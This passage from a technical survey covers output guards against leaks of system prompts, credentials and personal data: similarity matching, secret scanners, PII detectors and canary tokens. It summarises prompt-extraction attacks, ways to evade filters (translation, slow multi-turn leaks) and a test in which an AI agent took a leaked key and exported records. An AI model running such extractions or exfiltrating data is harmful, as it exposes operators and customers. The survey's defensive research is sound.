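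Guardrails AI's *Detect System Prompt Leakage* (2026) documents a ready-made check of this kind, built on the open-source library rapidfuzz. The developer supplies the system prompt, and the check fails any reply whose similarity to it scores above a threshold, by default 40 out of 100. In the documentation's example, the prompt is "You are a helpful assistant." The reply "Here is some safe output." passes, and "I am a helpful assistant." fails.

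The failing reply in that example reveals almost nothing, since any chatbot might describe itself as a helpful assistant. The documentation doesn't name the measure it uses, but on the common measure described above, the failing reply scores about 87 and the safe one about 38, just under the threshold of 40. Unrelated English sentences share many letters in the same order, so harmless text can easily score close to that threshold.

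Length also distorts the score. If the chatbot's whole reply is an exact copy of the 73-character refund rule and the guard compares it with a 3,000-character prompt, the common measure gives about 5 out of 100. A developer can avoid this by comparing the reply with one sentence of the prompt at a time, or by choosing a measure that scores only the best-matching stretch. Guardrails AI gives no error rates, so a developer would have to test the threshold on real replies before relying on it.

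### What to leave out of the comparison

The shop's system prompt probably contains its returns policy, which the chatbot should quote, and perhaps a greeting that it should repeat word for word. If the guard protects these passages, it will block correct answers. Protecting boilerplate that appears in both confidential and public documents, such as legal disclaimers and email signatures, causes the same problem. Henzinger (2006), in *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, tested shingling on 1.6 billion web pages and found high precision for pairs of pages on different sites but poor results for pairs on the same site, probably because those pages share menus and standard text.

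Schleimer and colleagues also ran a plagiarism detector for programming assignments, which had to ignore the code that instructors handed out. They fingerprinted that code separately and discarded any match with it. Shapira and colleagues automated this by comparing confidential documents with a set of non-confidential ones and dropping every fingerprint that appeared even once in the non-confidential set. Where people may have labelled documents wrongly, they advise requiring more than one appearance, because a confidential file mislabelled as non-confidential would otherwise lose its protection.

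Gessiou, Vu and Ioannidis (2011), in *IRILD*, went further by removing phrases that appeared on the organisation's public website or for which a search engine returned more than about 10,000 results. They always kept phrases containing numbers, since those are often telephone numbers, dates or sums of money. Their test used 50 emails as confidential documents and 200 others as outgoing mail, all from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. The pruning removed between 21% and 58% of the fingerprints, depending on their length, and greatly reduced false positives without missing any more leaks.

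Sending phrases from confidential documents to a search engine can itself leak them. Gessiou and colleagues spread their queries over many computers and several search engines to make the documents hard to reconstruct. A chatbot's operator can more safely get harmless phrases from replies that staff have already reviewed and approved.

### How accurate these methods were in DLP research

Shapira and colleagues compared ordinary fingerprinting with an extended version that lets runs of words skip a few words and sorts each run alphabetically, so text can still match after a word is substituted or the order changes. They tested both methods on two data sets. One contained 6,102 Reuters news articles, of which they treated the 310 about international trade as confidential. The other contained 3,036 passages from old books that people had been paid to rewrite in different words. Both methods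 detected full, near and partial copies perfectly.

The table shows the best results for harder cases. Each figure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen leak scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless document. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Test | Ordinary fingerprints | Extended fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Short excerpt with synonyms swapped in, placed inside another article | 0.991 | 0.9999 |
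| Whole passage rewritten by a person | 0.923 | 0.986 |
| Excerpt from a confidential article the system had never seen | 0.842 | 0.963 |

These figures are probably optimistic. The researchers tried about 3,000 combinations of settings for each test, and an operator choosing settings in advance would be unlikely to find the best one. The synonym test also seems to have been milder than intended. A program was supposed to replace every third word, which would have broken every run of three words, yet ordinary fingerprints of three to five words still scored about 0.99. The program presumably found no synonym for many words. On the passages that people rewrote, the extended method's best setting stored about 46 times as many records as the ordinary method's and ran at an eighth of the speed.

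Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Detection of Transformed Data Leaks*, showed how an innocent change to a text can make n-gram overlap miss leaks. They treated 50 Enron emails as secrets and posted them through the blogging software WordPress, which replaced every space with a plus sign. Overlap of eight-character n-grams, which they describe as standard in commercial products, caught 63.8% of the leaks. Their method, which lines up the two texts in order and allows for gaps, caught every leak. They report "false positive" rates of 8.9% for overlap and 0.8% for alignment, but their formula gives the share of alarms that were false, not the share of harmless messages flagged.

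Removing punctuation and spaces before the comparison would have undone that change, but it would not have helped in their next test, where they replaced one character in every eight with a random one. At one threshold, alignment still caught over 80% of the leaks and n-gram overlap caught none, as expected, since every run of eight characters contained a changed one. Alignment also depends on order, so it is less likely to flag a text that contains the same fragments scattered about. It takes more computation, which grows with the product of the two texts' lengths, but the amount is manageable for one reply and one system prompt. Shu and colleagues designed it for accidental leaks and say it is not meant to detect deliberate ones.

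Text classifiers, which learn from labelled examples what confidential documents look like, are the main alternative where nobody has fingerprinted the document. Shapira and colleagues argued that classifiers are prone to false positives and cannot spot a confidential paragraph inside a long harmless document, because they judge the text as a whole. They did not test a classifier, though. *Data loss prevention based on text classification in controlled environments* adds that researchers have done little to test classifiers on confidential text that someone has summarised, rewritten or pasted into another document. Evidence from real leaks is also scarce. Shapira and colleagues used news and novels because they could find no public data set of leaks.

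### A filter for system prompts

*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) reports a direct test of matching on language models. The filter replaces a reply with a refusal if the reply contains the entire system prompt or shares a run of words with it longer than a set threshold. The researchers tried the filter with five models and three collections of system prompts, using three kinds of attack, each a single message that pressed the model to print its prompt word for word. They counted an attack as successful if the reply's cosine similarity to the prompt, a score for how close two texts are in meaning, was at least 0.9.

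Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 29% and 99% of the time, depending on the combination. With the filter, the success rate was 5% or less in 40 of the 45 combinations. The filter helped most on models that were prone to leaking. On Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, attacks still succeeded 65% to 75% of the time when protective instructions were added to the prompt, but only 0% to 21% of the time with the filter. On GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, the protective instructions alone stopped every attack, so the filter could not improve on them.

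The worst result was with Llama-3, where one attack still succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 67% without the filter. That result and the other four above 5% came from a collection of very short prompts, often only a sentence or two. A likely explanation is that, as in the refund example, a small change in a short prompt may leave no run of words long enough to trigger the filter while barely changing the meaning.

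The attacks were unusually easy for the filter to catch. All three asked for an exact copy, which matching detects best, and Das and colleagues did not adapt any of them to evade the filter, for instance by asking for a translation. The success measure also excludes partial leaks, so a reply that revealed one valuable paragraph of a long prompt could count as a successful defence. Das and colleagues report neither the threshold they used nor how often the filter blocked harmless replies, so their results don't show how much the filter would disrupt a working chatbot.

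## Recognising credentials and personal data by their form

Many credentials have a recognisable form that a guard can search for. This can catch credentials that matching against a stored copy misses because they reach the context unplanned, such as a password that a customer pastes into the chat or a key in a configuration file that a coding agent opens. The guard may have a copy of that file as part of the context but no record of which string in it is the key. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes two such routes into the context: a program prints a credential when the agent runs it, or someone writes one into the agent's plain-language instructions.

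### Prefixes and nearby words

Some services begin every key with the same characters. For instance, an access key ID from Amazon Web Services (AWS) is usually AKIA followed by 16 capital letters or digits, a pattern that a regular expression can specify exactly. A random string of capital letters and digits would begin with AKIA about once in 1.7 million times, so a match is rarely accidental.

Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, used such formats to search public code on GitHub. They created ten sets of credentials at each service they considered risky, and found distinctive formats for 15 kinds of API key and four kinds of private key. Their search ran for nearly six months in 2017 and 2018 and also covered a snapshot of 3.4 million repositories. It found 201,642 different keys.

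A string can fit a format without being a key, so the researchers discarded any match that contained a common word of five or more letters, a run such as "XXXX" or "ABCD", or an unusual mix of characters for its type. About 99% of the matches survived. They call this figure precision, but it rests on their own filters, since for ethical reasons they never tried a key. From a manual review of 240 matches, they estimated that 89% of the keys were sensitive. A key that a developer made for a software test, for example, is real but may not give access to anything. They couldn't measure recall, because nobody has a full list of the secrets on GitHub, and they left out passwords, which have no fixed form.

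If a key has no prefix, a scanner can require a related word nearby. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes how TruffleHog, an open-source scanner, does this for the fitness service Strava. It accepts a string of 40 lower-case letters and digits only if "strava" appears within 40 characters. This method can still produce false positives. TruffleHog reported part of a web address, "add-a-file-using-the-", as a GitLab token because it had the right length and the address contained the word "gitlab".

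Companies that issue keys can make them easier to recognise. GitHub's tokens once contained only hexadecimal characters (the digits and the letters a to f), which made them look like many other identifiers. GitHub's *Authentication token format updates are generally available* (2021) announced a wider alphabet and prefixes such as "ghp_". GitHub expected the prefix alone to reduce the false positive rate of its scanning to 0.5%.

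### Check digits

The last digit of a payment card number depends on all the others, so software can reject most numbers that merely have the right length. The Luhn test works like this:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit, beginning with the one next to the last.
2. If a doubled digit exceeds 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

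Payment companies publish the number 5555 5555 5555 4444 for testing software. Each doubled 5 becomes 10 and then 1, and each doubled 4 becomes 8:

| | Digits |
|---|---|
| Card number | 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 4 4 4 4 |
| After steps 1 and 2 | 1 5 1 5 1 5 1 5 1 5 1 5 8 4 8 4 |

The total is 60, so the number passes. Changing any single digit would make it fail. But one random number in ten passes by chance, so a shop with 16-digit order numbers would still have a tenth of them flagged as cards. The test card also passes, although it can't be used for purchases.

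The last six characters of a GitHub token encode a 32-bit checksum, which a scanner can verify without contacting GitHub. A random string with the right prefix would pass this check about once in 4.3 billion tries.

### Entropy

Many keys have neither a prefix nor a check digit, but they do look random. Scanners measure this with Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the string's characters that are character $i$. In a string of 20 different characters, each share is 1/20 and the sum is $\log_2 20$, or 4.32 bits per character. A hexadecimal string has only 16 possible characters, so its entropy can't exceed $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits per character, however long it is. A threshold of 4.3 would therefore miss every hexadecimal key.

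Lowering the threshold also flags harmless identifiers. Git, which tracks changes to code, labels each commit with a hash, traditionally 40 hexadecimal characters long. Such a hash typically scores about 3.7, as does a hexadecimal key of the same length. Nothing in the characters shows that only the key grants access.

Entropy also ignores the order of the characters, so the first 20 letters of the alphabet score 4.32 bits, the same as any other 20 different characters. Basak and colleagues give the example of "ThisIsAReallyLongString", which scores about 4.1 bits, almost the same as a random-looking string of 47 characters.

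Entropy checks miss memorable passwords because these passwords are short and tend to repeat characters. A string of $n$ characters can't score more than $\log_2 n$, which is 3.32 for ten characters, and repetition lowers the score further. "Summer2026!" scores 3.10, less than the word "responsibility" at 3.32, so a threshold low enough to catch the password would also flag a good deal of plain English.

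For these reasons, entropy works better as a second filter than as a detector. *Agent Audit* (2026), a scanner for the code of agent applications, first checks for more than 40 patterns and then uses entropy to reject placeholders. It also assigns lower confidence to matches from test and example files, but this clue isn't available when monitoring a chatbot's replies.

### How accurate secret scanners have been

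Basak and colleagues compared nine scanners on 818 public repositories, in which earlier researchers had labelled 97,479 candidate strings by hand and judged 15,084 to be real secrets. Most candidates (66,690) were random strings and identifiers such as commit hashes, and only 524 of those were secrets. The table shows results for six of the scanners, in versions from 2022 and 2023. For recall, a secret counts as found if the scanner reported it at least once in the repository.

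| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's own scanner | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| An unnamed commercial product | 25% | 48% |
| ggshield | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | Under 1% | 67% |

The other three had precision of 5% or less and recall of 38% or less. Gitleaks and TruffleHog had an advantage because the benchmark's builders had used both to collect candidates. The low precision came mostly from loose rules, such as one that treated any word ending in "key" or "token" as a credential, and from entropy checks that flagged commit hashes.

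Later evidence suggests that false alarms are still the main problem. In *Argus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had security specialists judge 2,000 randomly chosen TruffleHog findings from public code, and fewer than 3.4% were real secrets. The rules for GitHub and GitLab tokens produced 72.4% of all findings, many of which were commit hashes.

Whether a scanner detects a key also depends on the surrounding text. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, tested Gitleaks, TruffleHog and a scanner of Mishra's own on generated credentials of ten types, placed in 12 settings where they might appear in code. Gitleaks detected nine of the types in the usual setting but missed six of those nine every time in another common setting. In a separate comparison of the three tools, Mishra's scanner detected all ten types, Gitleaks eight or nine and TruffleHog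 six. Each scanner either always or never detected a given type, so testing 40 samples of a type gave no more information than testing one. With only ten types to compare, the differences were not statistically significant, and Mishra declines to rank the tools.

In that study, which scanner raised the most false alarms depended on the test material. Mishra's scanner raised 17 on 700 harmless lines, 200 of which were made to resemble secrets, while the other scanners raised none. On real code from three outside projects, Mishra's scanner raised the fewest, with 10, compared with 12 for Gitleaks and 27 for TruffleHog.

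An output guard inspects chat replies, where a key may appear in a sentence, a table or a block of code, so results from repositories are a rough guide at best. The shop's developer would learn more by planting dummy keys in a few hundred real replies and counting how many the guard catches. *SecretSifter* (2026) is closer to an output guard because it scans live web traffic. But its author tested it on only one organisation's applications and wrote several of the rules already knowing which credentials were in use there, so its recall is weak evidence of how well it would perform elsewhere.

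### Asking the issuing service

A scanner can settle most doubts about a key by using it to make a harmless request to the service that issued it, which is called live verification. For AWS, the scanner only looks up which account the key belongs to, and it needs only the status code of the response.

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested candidate keys for 14 services, using a September 2025 crawl of about 10 million websites. TruffleHog found roughly 2 million candidates, of which 1,748 (0.09%) worked. Almost all the failures came from the rule for GitHub's old hexadecimal tokens, which matched 1.9 million strings, including session IDs and file fingerprints. Only 119 of those strings worked. Excluding GitHub and Cloudflare, whose rule is also loose, 1,609 of about 7,500 candidates (21%) worked. The rate was 85% for Telegram, whose keys have a distinctive structure.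 It was 42% for Stripe, but most of the failed Stripe strings were probably real keys that their owners had since cancelled.

Basak and colleagues found that verification raised TruffleHog's precision from 6% to 90%, while its reports fell from about 91,000 to 611. The number of real secrets it reported also fell, from 5,426 to about 550. Many of the missing secrets had presumably expired, but TruffleHog also omits working keys when it can't reach the service to check them.

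Verification has its own risks. Meli and colleagues avoided it because using a stranger's key might run up a bill, exhaust a usage limit or expose private information. These risks are smaller when an operator checks its own keys, but the request can go to the wrong company. According to *Secrets Story*, a post by the security vendor Semgrep, Stripe and Apideck both use the prefix "sk_live_", and DeepSeek's keys resemble OpenAI's older ones. Verifying a database address is riskier still, because the guard would have to contact the server named in the address, which an attacker may have chosen.

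The check also takes time, and it can't cover a customer's password or a key to the shop's internal database. It is safer for a guard to withhold the reply whenever the pattern matches, and to verify the key afterwards to decide how urgently someone needs to revoke it.

### Letting a language model judge the candidates

A language model can use the text around a candidate to tell, for example, that it comes from a tutorial. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) used regular expressions to find candidates, then gave a model each one with about 200 characters of surrounding code. They tested this on 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings from the benchmark used by Basak and colleagues. Given a few examples, GPT-4o reached 93% precision and 95% recall. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did better after training on 24,000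 labelled candidates, raising four false alarms and missing 37 secrets. It took about 0.2 seconds per candidate on one graphics card.

Half of the test strings were secrets, which raises the measured precision. If only 3.4% of candidates were real, as in Wang and colleagues' sample, the same error rates would give a precision of about 33% for GPT-4o and 93% for the trained model. The trained model's results may also be too optimistic because the benchmark's 15,084 secrets include only 4,457 different ones. The researchers split the data at random, so copies of the same secret could be in both the training and test sets.

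Wang and colleagues' own system, Argus, has several GPT-4o agents examine each TruffleHog finding. They check the string's format, then the text around it, then how the rest of the project uses it. On 97 cases, 57 of them real, Argus reached 96% precision and 95% recall. Accuracy was 95% with all the checks, but 77% when the agents couldn't look at the rest of the project. A chatbot's reply has no project behind it, so the lower figure is the better estimate of how accurate a guard would be. The guard could instead check where in the context the string came from, though Wang and colleagues didn't test that. Both studies used models from 2024, and current ones would probably judge better.

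### Personal data

Email addresses, card numbers and national identity numbers have fixed forms, but names and street addresses don't. A detector finds names and street addresses with a named-entity model, which labels words by their role in the sentence. The model should mark "Rose Banks" as a person in "send it to Rose Banks" and ignore the same words in "the rose banks along the drive".

Microsoft's Presidio, which *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes as current practice in companies, combines regular expressions with such a model. Presidio can run on the operator's own machines. Amazon and Google offer detectors as cloud services, but the operator then has to send them the text it wants to protect.

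Detectors' scores vary widely between tests. Most studies report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports F1 between 95% and 100% for rules that find email addresses, access tokens and bank cards. Presidio scored only 14% on *PIIBench* (2026), which combines many data sets, yet this was the best score of the detectors tested. Presidio found no organisations and none of the 23 card numbers. Its card rule includes the Luhn test, so it was correct to reject the card numbers if they were made up and failed that test.

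Newer models do better on names and addresses. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) tested OpenAI's detector of that name on 32 benchmarks. The detector beat Presidio on every data set labelled for personal data, by 0.12 to 0.42 in F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but failed on text in non-Latin scripts. Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026), in *GLiNER2-PII*, report that their model, which recognises 42 types of personal data, beat OpenAI's detector and three others on SPY, a benchmark of legal and medical text. That ranking is shaky because, as *GLiNER Guard* points out, SPY labels mainly the personal data of a text's author, so a detector loses precision when it correctly finds somebody else's phone number.

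None of these detectors can identify whose data it has found, so a guard that relied on one alone would stop customers from seeing their own addresses. To prevent this, the application can give the guard the logged-in customer's record and have it ignore any detection that matches the record, the shop's public contact details or anything the customer typed earlier. The record should include gift delivery addresses, which the customer supplied even though they belong to other people. The guard should block any other address it detects.

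### Example keys and invented ones

A chatbot that helps programmers will often write strings that look like credentials. Documentation contains many sample keys, and a model explaining how to connect to a cloud service may well repeat one. Meli and colleagues' filters caught some of these keys because the keys contained the word "example". A guard can also keep a list of published samples, including test card numbers, and ignore any output that matches.

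Models also make up keys that nobody has published. Such a key can have the right prefix, length and randomness, and so pass every test of form except a checksum. This makes counts of pattern matches hard to interpret. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings formatted like API keys, posted by 101 agents. At least one matched the format of Anthropic's keys. The count does not separate working keys from cancelled or invented ones.

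An output guard can often distinguish a leaked key from a harmless one by searching the model's context for the string. If the shop's chatbot writes a key that appears in a document it has just retrieved, the guard should treat it as a leak. If the string appears nowhere in the context, the model probably made it up or repeated a sample from its training data, and the guard can let it through or replace it with an obvious placeholder. Replacing it is safer, because models occasionally reproduce real keys from their training data, and a key copied from the context with a small change would not match the search.

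## Planting canary tokens

A canary token is a unique string or file that an operator plants among real data and never uses for anything else. If it appears in an output, or if someone tries to use it, something has leaked. A guard that searches for the canary doesn't need to recognise the secret itself, but it will miss a leak that contains the secret without the canary.

### From honeytokens to prompts

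The idea is older than computers. By some accounts, mapmakers added invented towns and roads to their maps to detect when a competitor had copied their work. In *The Cuckoo's Egg*, Cliff Stoll describes planting files to track a German hacker. The files included a postal address where readers could supposedly request more documents.

The word "honeytoken" dates from February 2003, when Augusto Paes de Barros used it in a mailing-list message that Spitzner forwarded to another list (*HoneyTokens*, 2003). Paes de Barros adapted it from "honeypot", a computer that defenders set up only to attract intruders, and used it to mean "information that shouldn't be flowing over the network". Six weeks later, in *Honeytokens and detection*, Spitzner (2003) proposed adding invented social security numbers to a database and having network monitors look for them.

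Spitzner gave more examples in an article for Symantec (2003). A hospital could create a record for a patient called John F. Kennedy, which no doctor would have a reason to open. A company could put an email containing a login for a fake financial server in its finance chief's inbox. Anyone who tried the login would reveal that they had read the chief's mail.

Others developed the idea for particular uses. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Juels and Rivest with honeywords, decoy entries in a password database that trigger an alert if a thief cracks one and logs in with it. It also describes Canarytokens, an online service that issues decoy links, documents and domain names.

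### Markers and decoys

Spitzner's examples work in two ways. The invented social security number is a marker, a string that a monitor searches for in outgoing data. A guard can use a marker to stop a leak before delivery, but only if the marker passes through a route the guard inspects, in a form the guard recognises.

A canary token is a decoy, such as a fake login, key, link or file, that raises an alarm when someone uses it. It can work even if the output monitor missed the leak, for example because the secret left through a log. But the alarm comes only after the data has leaked, and it never comes if the thief doesn't use the decoy.

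The shop could use both by putting a random string in the chatbot's instructions for the guard to find and leaving a decoy database key in a configuration file. If the guard also searched for the decoy key, the key would serve as a marker too.

### A marker in the system prompt

For a chatbot, the check works like this:

1. When a conversation starts, the application generates a random string and stores it with the conversation's number.
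2. The application inserts the string into the system prompt.
3. The guard searches every output for the string, including the arguments of tool calls.
4. If the guard finds the string, it stops the output and records which conversation produced it.

Using a new string for each conversation helps the operator trace a leak. If a copy of the prompt turns up on a website months later, the string in it identifies the conversation it came from.

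The string has to be long enough that it won't appear by accident. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested two open-source tools that include this check. By default, Rebuff uses 8 hexadecimal characters and Vigil uses 16. Each character carries four bits, so there are $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible strings of 8 characters and $2^{64}$ (about 18 quintillion) of 16.

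A commit hash could contain a hexadecimal marker by chance, whereas ordinary prose contains no long hexadecimal strings. A 40-character hash contains 33 runs of 8 characters and 25 runs of 16, so the chance that it contains a given marker is about one in 130 million for an 8-character marker and one in 740 quadrillion for a 16-character marker. The table shows how often a service would get a false match if it sent a million replies a day, each containing one commit hash.

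| What the guard searches for | 8 characters | 16 characters |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation's marker | Once in 130 days | Once in 2 billion years |
| The markers of a million conversations | Once in 11 seconds | Once in 2,000 years |

Eight characters are enough if the guard checks each reply for one marker. A longer string is much safer if the operator also wants to search for old markers, for instance in logs or on public websites.

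A model may also miscopy the string. *AgentFairBench* (2026) accepts copies with up to about four wrong characters out of 28, though its canary is of a different sort, a string planted to show whether a model's training data included a set of test questions. If a guard accepted up to two wrong characters, a random 8-character string would match a given marker of that length about once in 670,000 tries, and a random 16-character string would match a 16-character marker about once in 680 trillion.

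An operator can also plant markers in data. The shop could add orders from invented customers to its database. No real customer's question should retrieve them, so an invented name in a reply would show that the separation between customers had failed. Markers are better at detecting bulk theft than small leaks. With ten invented customers among 10,000, one randomly chosen record has a 0.1% chance of being a marker, while a random set of 1,000 has about a 65% chance of including at least one.

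### Leaks that left the marker behind

The check works only if a model that repeats its instructions also repeats the marker. To test this, Gakh and Bahsi built a chatbot on GPT-3.5-turbo that answered questions about stored documents. They wrote 11 classes of extraction prompts, ranging from plain requests to combinations of four techniques, and from each class kept 1,000 prompts that leaked the instructions. They also collected 1,000 harmless prompts.

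Vigil's default check caught none of the 11,000 extraction prompts. Rebuff's caught about 1% of the prompts in four classes and almost none in the other seven.

The model had repeated the instructions but omitted the marker. Vigil and Rebuff both put the marker before the first sentence and enclose it in special characters. Gakh and Bahsi suggest that the model did not treat the marker as part of the "instructions" that the prompts asked for. When they moved it between the second and third sentences, Vigil's check still caught nothing and Rebuff's caught only a few leaks. After questioning the model by hand, they concluded that it left out Vigil's marker because it interpreted the enclosing characters as code-comment syntax.

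They then added a line to the end of the system prompt in Rebuff's version, calling the marker a secret and telling the model to include it only when someone asked for the instructions. Detection rose to an average of 72%, ranging from 41% to 94% by class of attack. Plain requests, which a curious user is most likely to try, had the lowest rate (41%), followed by plain requests with altered spelling (42%). Some prompts may have stopped leaking the instructions once the line was added, in which case the check's true recall was higher.

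GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and both tools appear abandoned. Only about 2% of the same extraction prompts worked on GPT-4o, and 19% worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may be better or worse at copying markers. A developer can measure this by extracting the application's own prompt repeatedly and counting how many leaks include the marker. It may help to write the marker into a sentence the model would naturally copy, for instance as the version number of the returns policy, but Gakh and Bahsi did not test this.

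### What a match and a silence are worth

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 50 of 1,000 replies contain a leak. A random 16-character marker almost never appears by chance, so a reply that contains it has almost certainly leaked something from the prompt. If the guard finds no marker, the chance that the reply contains a leak depends on the check's recall, $r$:

$$P(\text{leak} \mid \text{no match}) = \frac{50(1-r)}{950 + 50(1-r)}$$

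With a recall of 1%, the absence of an alert lowers the chance of a leak from 5% to 4.95%, so the operator learns almost nothing from it. With a recall of 72%, the chance falls to about 1.5%, but 14 of the 50 leaks still go undetected.

A marker also detects a leak only if the leaked text includes it. A reply can quote the last paragraph of a long prompt without including a marker from the first, so a long prompt needs several. A guard that holds the whole prompt can compare replies with it directly, even if the model doesn't copy a marker. Markers remain useful where the operator would rather not store the prompt. For example, an outside logging service can search for a random string without holding the confidential text.

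The extra instruction that improved detection makes the check depend on the model's compliance, which an output guard is supposed to avoid. It also conflicts with any line that forbids the model to reveal its prompt, because it implies that the model may answer a request for its instructions. Anyone who extracts the prompt can also read how the check works.

The instruction can also cause false alarms if the model mistakes a harmless question, such as what the chatbot can do, for a request for its instructions. Gakh and Bahsi worded it to discourage this, though they acknowledge that models are bad at keeping secrets. They don't report a separate false-alarm rate for the check, but they included it in a combined system where it could raise an alarm by itself. That system flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, so the check's own rate was at most 1.6%.

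A match also becomes weaker evidence of a leak, because the model may follow the instruction and print the marker but refuse to reveal anything else. The guard has then detected an attempt to extract the prompt, but the prompt itself hasn't leaked.

### Decoys that someone has to use

In April 2025, an intruder stole credentials from Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, by exploiting a flaw in one of the company's automated GitHub workflows. According to Wiz, the intruder encrypted the stolen data, so a filter searching for known strings would have found nothing.

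Grafana Labs had planted decoy AWS keys among its real secrets, as its *Canary tokens* (2025) describes. An intruder ran TruffleHog, a secret scanner, to find out which of the stolen keys worked. TruffleHog tried a decoy key on AWS, in an account monitored by Thinkst, which supplied the decoys. Staff received an alert and contained the intrusion within minutes. Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025) confirms that the alert came when someone tried to use the decoys, and reports no access to production systems or customer data.

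Grafana Labs had made some of its AWS decoys available across the organisation and put others in single repositories, so an alert could show where the intruder had got in. The free version of these decoys would have raised no alarm, because TruffleHog recognises it without contacting AWS.

Canary tokens also produce false alarms. Several Grafana employees triggered some while exploring, before the company had announced that it was using them. Grafana advises against planting many in public repositories, where automated scanners will find and test them.

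A year later, decoys did not prevent a larger theft at the same company. Malicious code stole credentials on 11 May 2026, and staff replaced all but one they overlooked. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) recounts that an attacker used the overlooked credential to copy every repository, starting on 14 May. A ransom claim alerted the security team to the theft about 43 hours later. The review mentions no canary alert. An attacker who already has a working credential may have no reason to try others, including decoys.

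Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for the chance of detection when a model's context contains $m$ real credentials and $k$ decoys, and an attacker extracts one at random:

$$P(\text{detect}) = \frac{k}{m+k}(1-\beta)$$

Here $\beta$ is the chance that the guard misses a leaked decoy. With one real key, three decoys and a guard that never misses, the attacker triggers an alarm 75% of the time. If the application keeps all its real keys out of the context, $m$ is zero and any key the attacker extracts is a decoy.

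The formula assumes that the attacker can't tell the decoys from the real keys. A wrong checksum or a label showing which key belongs to a working tool could reveal a decoy. Chauhan and Revankar therefore generated decoys that imitated the character patterns of real credentials.

The researchers also searched the model's text for the decoys, using them as markers of a leak. The search caught 30% of single-message attacks, with no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. It caught only three of 50 invented conversations (6%) in which an attack leaked a secret slowly. It did not cover tool-call arguments, where agents often use credentials.

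### Decoys and AI agents

Some intruders are now AI agents, which may behave differently from people around decoys. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) first gave an agent access to a mock records service that had decoys and leaked a real key. In both sessions with decoys, the agent ignored them, took the real key and exported the records.

Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions under three conditions. With the real key exposed, the agent exported the records in all 20 sessions. With the leak closed, it exported them in none of the 20. When a decoy key replaced the leaked one, the agent again never succeeded. The decoy also let the service identify the agent and cut it off in 19 of those 20 sessions. The agents ran on small models, so stronger models might behave differently.

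In another test, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but used the decoy it found instead, and the service cut it off. A person with a working key would be unlikely to make that mistake. Ghifiardi therefore recommends temporary blocks for AI agents, such as the 15-minute one in the experiment.

It is unclear how often agents will recognise decoys. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), one attack agent correctly identified honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt included clues for recognising them, and 19% of the time without the clues. But agents may not avoid a trap they recognise, since *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which agents kept acting on traps that they said they had recognised.

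### Files that reveal an upload

If an employee pastes a confidential document into an outside AI service, the company's own output guard never sees it. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, propose hiding an identifier in the document's text, so that the AI service can detect it before the model reads the document. (Steganography means concealing a message inside something that looks ordinary.)

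One method of planting canary tokens hides an identifier in an existing document by adding invisible characters and replacing some letters and spaces with lookalikes. Another uses GPT-2, a small language model, to write a decoy document whose word choices encode the identifier, and then adds some of the same character marks. The organisation planting the tokens computes each identifier from a secret key and the file's name, and the AI service checks any identifier it finds against a list.

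The researchers tested each method on 100 documents. The table shows how often the filter recovered the identifier after different kinds of handling.

| What happened to the text before submission | Marked existing documents | Generated decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copying and reformatting | 100% | 99% |
| Standard clean-up by software | 100% | 99% |
| Clean-up aimed at removing hidden marks | 0% | 97% |
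| Paraphrase by a language model | 0% | 0% |

The filter found no valid identifier in 100 unmarked documents. Using more kinds of mark did not always help. Adding altered spaces to the generated decoys cut recovery after the targeted clean-up from 97% to zero, because removing those spaces damaged the text that the word-choice decoder needed.

Raz and colleagues also tested the filter against prototype ransomware that sent stolen files to a language model to judge their value. The filter ran in a proxy between the ransomware and the model. Without it, the attack finished in about three minutes. With it, the proxy detected a canary file after 63 seconds in one run and 113 seconds in another, and blocked all further requests before the ransomware had encrypted anything. Each method was run only once. The decoys had tempting names, and the ransomware submitted their text unaltered.

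The scheme works only if the AI service, or a proxy that the organisation controls, runs the filter. It can't detect documents that someone gives to a model on their own machine, and it may miss a short excerpt that doesn't contain the whole identifier.

The shop could use such marks to catch an agent that attaches a whole file to an email, because the attachment would keep the hidden characters. The marks would be less reliable in a chatbot's replies, because a model that quotes a document writes the passage out again and may drop the hidden characters, as GPT-3.5-turbo dropped the markers.

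## Detecting leaks by meaning and probability

When a model restates its instructions in its own words, the reply may contain none of the planted markers and no long run of words from the original. A guard can still catch such a leak by comparing the reply's meaning with that of the instructions, by having a second model read the reply, or by measuring how probable the reply was under the model that wrote it. If an attacker collects the secret in pieces too small to recognise, the guard has to check the whole conversation.

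### Comparing meanings

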